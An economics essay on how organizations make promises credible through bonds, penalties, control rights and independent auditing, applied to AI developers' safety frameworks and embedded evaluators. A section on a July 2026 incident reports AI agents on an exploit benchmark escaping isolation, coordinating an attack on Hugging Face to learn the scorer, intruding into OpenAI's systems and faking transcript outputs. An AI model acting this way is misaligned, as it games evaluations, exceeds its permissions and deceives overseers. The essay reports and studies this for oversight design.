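# How organizations make promises credible: bonds, hostages and third-party enforcement, with the record of AI developers

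## What makes an organization's promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise backed by something that makes keeping it the promiser's best choice, or its only one, when the time comes. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises since the 1950s, mostly in settings where one side must act first and trust the other to act later, as a lender does with a king or a supplier with a manufacturer. An organization's promises are harder to make credible because the organization usually outlasts the people who made them.

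Tolland, an invented company, stores medical records for small clinics. Its founder sincerely promises, on the company's website and in person, that Tolland will never sell patients' records to insurers. Four hundred clinics sign up, and each spends months moving its files into Tolland's format. Eight years later the founder has retired and an investment fund owns the company. Growth has stalled, a loan falls due in the spring, and an insurer offers $30 million to rent access to the records. Tolland's lawyer points out that the promise mentioned only selling them. The company earns $4 million a year, and its new chief executive's bonus depends on this year's profit.

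Nobody in this story lied. The founder was sincere when she made the promise, but her sincerity doesn't bind a chief executive who never met her or a fund that bought the company expecting to use everything in it. Had she stayed, she would still have faced the loan and the offer. In *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, Lacker (1990) asks the general question of why anybody believes people who promise to take an action "which will not then be in their immediate interest". A clinic judging Tolland learns a little from the founder's character and much more from the position her successors will be in.

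### Cheap talk, incomplete contracts and specific investment

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make and go back on without losing anything. It can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead anyone, as when a restaurant says it closes at ten. It is unreliable when the speaker gains by being believed and then gains again by doing something else. North and Weingast (1989) give an example in *Constitutions and Commitment*. James I of England put the title of baronet up for sale at £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. Early buyers paid for a scarce title, with only the king's word that it would stay scarce. The sales had brought in £90,000 by 1614. James then cut the price and sold more titles than he had promised, and by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220.

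Writing a promise down gives limited assurance, because most contracts are incomplete. They leave out some circumstance that later matters, or they depend on facts a court cannot establish. Tolland's lawyer found such a gap between selling and renting. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains why such gaps are normal. Nobody can foresee every contingency, listing all the foreseeable ones is expensive, and going to court is slow and expensive even for a party with a good case.

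The clinics' months of work are a specific investment, meaning money or effort that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Klein and his co-authors give the example of a printing press that its owner installs for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the machine itself, spread over its life, costs another $4,000. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to that figure, capturing nearly $2,000 a day, because the owner does better to accept than to walk away. The owner can also press the publisher for a higher rent, since a newspaper suffers badly if it loses its press for even a few days.

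Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, calls this danger "hold-up." It does damage even if nobody ever cheats, because a publisher who fears it pays for standby presses it would not otherwise want, and a press owner who fears it buys a less specialized machine. The clinics are in the press owner's position. They could punish Tolland by leaving, but the money they have already spent makes leaving painful.

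### Where the idea comes from

The modern theory starts with Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price leaves him worse off than not buying the house. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In another version, the buyer sends an agent whose board has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

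Schelling also saw the bet's weak point. Because the third party can waive the penalty, the seller can offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. The same problem arises with any penalty that someone has the power to waive.

Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since nobody lends to a borrower beyond the reach of any court. He added that a commitment has to refer to something people can observe. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The announcement carried little conviction because the agency had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything.

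Klein and his co-authors studied this problem in industry. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. This protected Fisher's investment in stamping machinery but exposed General Motors to whatever price Fisher chose to charge. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and sent disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then rose, and by 1924 they were on more than 65 percent of General Motors' cars. Fisher was making far more bodies for each dollar of equipment at the same margin, and it refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

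The economist Ronald Coase and others criticized this account, and Klein defended it in 2000, according to Wikisum's *Klein*, a set of student notes on his reply. If the critics are right about Fisher, the case is weaker evidence that careful drafting fails in practice, but the printing-press arithmetic still holds. In 1983 Oliver Williamson added another remedy, in which one side places an asset at the other's mercy as a hostage.

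North and Weingast applied the argument to governments, which no outside court can compel to pay. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. For several years he paid no interest either. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the loan in 1628. On a simple theory of reputation, the Crown's wish to borrow again should have kept it honest. North and Weingast argue that a ruler whose survival is in doubt puts little value on future loans, so reputation fails to protect lenders in wartime, when they most need it.

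After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also tied particular taxes to particular loans and audited the spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. War with France explains why the government wanted the money, but not why lenders supplied so much more of it at lower rates.

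Historians still argue about how much of this the new rules caused. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, writes of the "insignificance" of the English Bill of Rights, and other critics find no sharp break in interest rates or in the protection of property around 1688. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that many of the rules had precedents but points to a change both sides had overlooked: Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. He calculates that the discounted value of the revenue Parliament could threaten to cut off rose from 7 percent of the Crown's yearly income under James II to 69 percent under William and Mary. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Cox's figures make a good case that something changed quickly,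 and they suggest that much of the credit belongs to the short-term tax grants rather than the Bill of Rights.

### Penalties and control rights

The English case contains two kinds of constraint. A penalty affects whether an organization wants to break its word, while a control right, which is a power to decide or to block, affects whether it can. The expiring taxes worked as a penalty because a king could still misuse the money, but Parliament would then be unwilling to renew the grant. The rule that Parliament had to agree to any change in a loan's terms was a control right. Schelling's house buyer shows the same difference. After making the bet, he can still pay $19,000 but would regret it, whereas the agent with a $16,000 limit cannot pay more.

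Penalties have to be large enough to deter a breach, and the amount needed can grow after everyone has signed. They also work badly on an organization fighting for survival, as the Stuart loans show. A control right does not depend on how much the organization would gain by breaking its promise, and its holder can consent to a new plan when circumstances really have changed. But it fails if the holder does not hear of the plan in time or does not want to refuse.

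North and Weingast asked why Parliament, with motives "no more lofty than those of the Crown", did not simply behave as the king had. Part of their answer is that any scheme to benefit one group at public expense now needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts. Parliament also represented the people whose property was at risk. A body with neither feature might have been a poor guardian.

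### Four questions to ask of a promise

Anyone designing or judging a promise can start with G, the organization's gain from breaking it at the moment it binds. For Tolland, G is $30 million. The founder could not have known that figure when she made the promise, but she could have guessed that a large store of medical records would attract offers.

Then, would anyone notice? Tolland and the insurer would sign a private agreement, and the clinics might never see it.

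The third factor is the organization's stake, S, which is what it would lose if someone noticed the breach. If only a penalty keeps the organization to its promise, and p is the chance that a breach is discovered, the promise is credible roughly when p × S is greater than G. Suppose a breach by Tolland has an even chance of being discovered, and the clinics able to leave would take $10 million of future profit with them. Tolland's expected loss is $5 million, against a gain of $30 million. The stake would have to exceed $60 million, or fifteen years of Tolland's profit, for the promise to be credible.

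A stake also needs somebody willing to impose it. Lacker's model shows how much this matters even when nobody goes to court. For example, a borrower might have $100 when going to court costs $10, which is taken out of whatever the court recovers. If he has promised $95, he can hand over a little more than $90 and keep the rest, because suing for the shortfall would cost the lender more than it recovered. The largest credible promise is therefore $90.

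Finally, a promise is more credible if someone else can stop a breach before it happens. If an association of the clinics held a veto over every agreement to share data, Tolland could not accept the insurer's offer on its own, however large, though the offer might tempt the association instead.

### What AI developers have promised

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made promises of this sort since 2023 in published safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company will test for and what it will do when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with such a policy. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described the core of these policies as an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, such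 as talking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model's release or further development until it does. Outsiders care because the harm would fall largely on people who have no contract with the developer and cannot inspect its models, and because the promise applies just when a valuable product is ready and a rival may be ahead. The wording leaves gaps like Tolland's. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI answered a complaint that it had not applied its framework's safeguards by calling the text "ambiguous", and no independent body existed to settle the point before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened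 or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited what competitors might do.

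## Working out what it will cost to keep the promise

All that Tolland's clinics could hold over the company was the business they could take elsewhere. Other promises have more behind them, and their stake has up to three parts: lost future business (L), a forfeited bond (B), and fines or damages (F). If p now covers proving a breach as well as noticing it, a risk-neutral organization keeps its promise when

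G ≤ p × (L + B + F)

A risk-neutral organization considers a 50% chance of losing $10 million as bad as a certain loss of $5 million.

G is easy to overstate if you count sales that a delay only postpones, or if you don't subtract the cost of serving customers from the revenue that is lost. It is also easy to understate, because customers who go to a rival during the delay may never come back.

Using a single p for all three losses is a simplification. Customers can leave because they suspect a breach, while whoever holds a bond usually needs proof before keeping it. When the chances differ, each loss needs its own p.

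L and F have little influence on an organization fighting for survival, as lenders to the Stuart kings found. A bond still influences it, because the organization has already handed over the money.

### A developer that promised to wait

Ardley, a hypothetical AI developer, promised two years ago that it would not release any model until an outside evaluator had cleared it. Its new model is ready, but the evaluator needs six months. Releasing the model now would earn Ardley $6 billion more than waiting. The release would be public, but Ardley could describe the model as an update to one the evaluator has already cleared, and it estimates a 50% chance that someone would prove otherwise. If someone did, Ardley would lose customers worth $4 billion in future profit. It has posted no bond and faces no fine.

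Its expected loss is half of $4 billion, or $2 billion, against a gain of $6 billion. The promise fails.

Rearranging the test shows that the bond, B, must be at least G/p − L − F to deter a breach. For Ardley, that is $12 billion minus $4 billion, or $8 billion. At $8 billion the expected loss only equals the gain, so a careful designer would ask for somewhat more.

Better evidence can reduce the bond needed. Suppose Ardley had agreed to register every model with the evaluator before training it, which would have made it much harder to pass off a new model as an update. If that raised p to 0.8, a bond of $3.5 billion would be enough.

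Then a rival launches a model as good as Ardley's. Customers who would have waited six months can now switch to it, and G rises to $18 billion. At p = 0.5 the bond must be $32 billion, four times what it was, although G has only tripled. The bond has to cover the whole increase because future business is still worth $4 billion.

| Chance that someone proves a breach | Bond needed when G is $6 billion | Bond needed when G is $18 billion |
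|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| 0.8 | $3.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 1.0 | $2 billion | $14 billion |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the required bond by $4.5 billion before the rival's launch and by $13.5 billion after it. Spending on evidence therefore reduces the bond most when breaking the promise is most tempting.

A veto is a control right, not a penalty, so it doesn't belong in this sum. If the evaluator held the only key to Ardley's release system, Ardley would still want to release the model but couldn't. G matters only indirectly, because the larger it is, the more Ardley can afford to spend on winning the evaluator's consent or getting around the lock. If Ardley can get around the lock, for instance by copying the model to another system, the veto is only another promise, and the same test applies to it.

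### Why safety promises bind when the gain is largest

Ardley's bad luck with its rival is close to normal, because safety frameworks tie their limits to new capabilities, which are also what customers pay for. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's tests, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against a general release. The concern was the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described the model as "both valuable and dangerous" because of this skill.

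Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organizations for defensive work when its annualized revenue had reached $30 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two months later the company released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone and kept a version called Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable 5 came with added blocks on dangerous requests. Anthropic had set the restriction itself and could lift it when it chose, so the episode is evidence that a fast-growing developer will accept some delay, but weak evidence of how long one would hold out while losing customers.

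Competition raises G at the same time. In the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints (quoted in TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*).

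### Ardley's numbers beside real ones

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50 percent from the second, according to one person who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies count revenue differently, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

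Anthropic therefore sold $28.5 billion in the six months to September. Ardley's $6 billion is about a fifth of that, but G is profit, not sales. Computing alone took 48 percent of Anthropic's sales in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), although that figure includes the cost of developing new models. If a developer saves 50 cents in costs for each dollar of sales it gives up, losing $6 billion of profit means losing $12 billion of sales, or about 42 percent of Anthropic's sales in those six months. Losing $18 billion of profit means losing $36 billion of sales, more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

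One model might be worth that much. Willison (2026), on his weblog, quotes a press report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35 percent partway through the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, and that the July launch of GPT-5.6 was behind the increase. That is about $10 billion more a year, or $5 billion over six months, before costs. The launch may not explain all of the increase, since OpenAI was also cutting prices. After launching its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told investors that annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Companies raising money have reason to make optimistic forecasts.

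The strongest model is not always the biggest seller. Willison reproduces July data from Ramp, which issues business credit cards, showing that the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic's models. He thinks Fable's price limited its sales.

Counting only sales lost during the delay, then, $6 billion is a high estimate for a single launch. Ardley's figures make sense only if some of the customers it loses stay away for years. There is some reason to think they would, because customers move to new models quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. Many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). They could therefore also punish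 a broken promise by leaving, if they cared enough about it.

Anthropic, the richest developer, could afford the bonds. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had $69.8 billion in purchase and lease payments due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A bond of $8 billion would tie up 6 percent of the cash. A bond of $32 billion would tie up 24 percent, or about half of what would remain after those payments. Anthropic has since raised another $107.3 billion from its listing and a private share sale. OpenAI would find it harder. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so a $32 billion bond would equal nearly nine months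 of losses at that rate.

### Penalties in a race between developers

Each developer's gain from cutting corners depends on what it expects the others to do. Ardley's test leaves this out because it treats the rival's launch as a chance event. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this interdependence with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

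In the model, developers from a population of 100 meet in pairs and race to finish a technology. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. Both earn modest sales along the way, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, which they share if they tie. An unsafe winner runs a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

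Because the prize is so large, two comparisons determine most of the results. The first is between two unsafe developers and two safe ones. The unsafe pair finishes s times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r, so the unsafe pair does better when s × (1 − r) is more than 1, or when r is below 1 − 1/s. The second is between being safe and being unsafe for a single developer that can't tell what its rival will do. If the rival is safe, being unsafe wins the whole prize instead of half, and if the rival is unsafe, being safe wins nothing. If the developer treats the two cases as equally likely, it prefers to be safe only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

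Han and colleagues mostly set s at 1.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers cut corners and are better off for it. Above 0.78, they choose safety without any pressure. Between the two, they face a dilemma in which both cut corners even though both would be better off safe. Ardley and its rival are in that dilemma if each would rather wait for the evaluator but neither trusts the other to wait.

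Sanctions help in the dilemma zone. But when developers in the model could punish all unsafe conduct, effective punishment that put little burden on the punisher also pushed developers toward safety at low risk, where fast, unsafe development is the better outcome under the model's assumptions. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would have to know how risky a technology was before anyone had used it.

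One remedy is to let developers choose whether to commit to safety. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then cuts corners is slowed down as a penalty, while one that refuses to sign can be unsafe without punishment. At low risk, developers that openly refused to sign came to dominate the population in the model. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that signed, kept their word and punished cheats took over. At higher risk, most developers were safe without signing. The results were similar whether the other signatory or an outside institution imposed the penalty.

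The signatories in the dilemma zone do well partly because they cut corners whenever the other side refuses to sign, so a refuser can't take advantage of them. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which signatories stayed safe even then, and safety was about the same. Weak punishment hurt the results more. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway. When the outside institution halved its penalty, the results in the dilemma zone were weaker.

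The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. In the model, an unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and a safe one at 1. The full penalty cuts the unsafe developer's speed by 1, to half that of its safe rival, so cheating no longer wins the race, however large the prize. By contrast, Ardley's $8 billion bond stops deterring cheating once G passes $6 billion. The nearest equivalent for Ardley would be an enforceable rule that takes an uncleared model off the market for longer than the six months it gained.

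The model leaves out several things that matter for a real promise. Signatories always detect cheating, so the model has no equivalent of p. A disaster harms only the developer that caused it, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the race. Counting that harm would shrink the range in which unsafe development is the better outcome and make the freedom to refuse look much less attractive. Developers are also either always safe or always unsafe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges this limit and suggests adding conditional and mixed strategies. Finally, as the number of racers rises above two, the zone in which developers choose safety unprompted shrinks and eventually disappears.

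Han and colleagues contrast AI developers, who "can simply deploy", with vaccine makers, who can't earn the prize until a regulator has approved the product. This veto before sale removes the reward for cutting corners on the tests the regulator checks, so no one has to work out how large a fine to threaten.

The safety frameworks published from 2023 to 2026 differ from the agreements in the model because developers adopted them separately, with no set penalty. The position Anthropic took in late 2026 is closer to that of a signatory without a partner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If the model is any guide, that stance can lead to safe conduct only once rivals have signed an agreement that carries a penalty.

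### Signs that the gain is larger than it looks

Anyone who sized a bond for Anthropic in late 2025 would probably have made it too small. That October, the company expected annualized revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion at best, according to a Reuters report summarized by Inc. Russia (2025). Annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion, 2.6 times the best case. If G and L had both grown by that factor, a bond of $8 billion would have needed to be about $21 billion. G can also fall, since growth slowed during 2026 and investors lowered their valuations of the company before its listing. A bond that is larger than necessary wastes some of the developer's money, but that is better than a bond so small that the promise fails.

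Sales figures also leave out what a model is worth inside the company that built it. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that the list-price value of its own use of Claude had exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock, since April 2026. Ardley keeps this benefit if it only promises not to release a model, since it can use the model internally while it waits for the evaluator, but loses it if it promises to stop training or to stop using the model inside the company. For a developer that expects each model to speed up the next, that loss could cost far more than six months of sales. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of improving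 AI.

A listed company's share price gives outsiders another way to estimate G, because it reflects the profits investors expect for years ahead. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue. If investors thought a six-month delay would lower that value by 1 percent, the delay would cost $15 billion, close to Ardley's worst case. But share prices move by more than that for no clear reason. On the first day of trading, in November 2026, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97, a fall of 13 percent, so nobody could detect a 1 percent effect from a single day's price.

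The people who decide whether to keep a promise may also gain more from breaking it than the company does. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have to keep most of those shares for up to a year, but other employees could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day. Anyone who sells before a breach becomes public gets the higher price and pays nothing toward the forfeited bond.

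## Making sure a broken promise would be noticed

The easier a breach is to prove, the smaller the bond Ardley has to post. An outsider needs four things to prove a breach. Suppose an auditor checks each year that Tolland is keeping patients' records away from insurers. She needs access to its contracts and to the logs of data leaving its servers. She needs enough competence to see that renting out the records does the same harm as selling them, and enough independence to write this down when Tolland would rather she didn't. She also needs to be free to publish what she finds, because the clinics can't leave over a report that only Tolland has read.

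A failure at any step hides the breach, so p is the product of the chances that each step works. If each of the four steps works 80 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, p is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Perfect access would raise it only to 0.51. A leak or a whistleblower can still expose what the auditor missed, but a designer can't rely on either.

### When a firm hires its own auditor

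An auditor who depends on a firm for next year's fee has a reason to go easy on it, and a reputation for leniency attracts other clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much harm this does and how much of it a regulator can undo.

They worked in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where since 1996 the High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to have technical degrees and get a new certificate every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator decertify anyone who filed false readings. But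 each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions under new rules. They assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these clients, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

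Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7 percent of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut that to roughly 5 percent. The improvement did not come from better auditors signing up, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them by lot under the new rules.

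These figures give a rough estimate of p. Under the old rules, about 44 percent of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported about 16 percent as over. If every violation they reported was real, they disclosed about 35 percent of the violations. The same calculation for the new rules gives about 86 percent. Ardley would need a bond of about $13 billion if its evaluator caught breaches at the first rate, and $3 billion at the second.

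About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of less water pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cut pollution because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reporting raised p for every plant, but only those with a large stake responded.

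The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered. They doubted that higher fees alone would have done much, since an unchecked auditor could keep the extra money and report as before. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors in a longer one. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

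### What outsiders could see of the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders can't check an AI developer's conduct the way they can sample a factory's chimney, because most of the evidence sits on the developer's own servers and they see what the developer shows them. An incident in July 2026 shows how much a developer can reveal. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into vulnerable software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

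Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps. They then tested how complete their data was, which few outside auditors get to do, by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant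 messages.

The investigation also had substantial limits. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI set the period under review, which ended on July 13, so the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fell outside it. The agreed questions also excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR had said before the report came out that a thorough investigation needs, among other things, transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behavior. In this case METR got the transcripts and the interviews.

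Even the evidence the investigators did have was hard to judge. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

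METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could tell readers whether the removals affected its conclusions. It said they did not, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Paying METR from a central pool, as in Gujarat, wouldn't have removed this worry, because METR risked losing access rather than a fee.

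### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said they could watch models being trained, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk to staff, report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Such access would close much of the gap that METR and Redwood faced in August.

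Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation groups published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators should have full control over what they publish, have no other significant business with the company they assess, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on other business.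 The deal also resembles the old Gujarat system, because the developer picks the evaluator and pays it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what the letter asked for. In October the company began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with other groups, including Hugging Face. It said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It had also been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. Those nonprofits wouldn't rely on Anthropic for fees, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

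The right to publish proved harder to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But information about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the model's risks.

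OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
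- Goodfire is analyzing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth.

Apollo has published unusually detailed terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports, which will list the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is useful evidence in itself.

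Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, since OpenAI gives assessors only the resources it thinks each evaluation needs. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence. Because the four assessors mostly study different things, they don't re-check one another's work as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

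Either company can also stop using an evaluator without anyone's permission. Apollo's assignment ends after four months anyway, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time.

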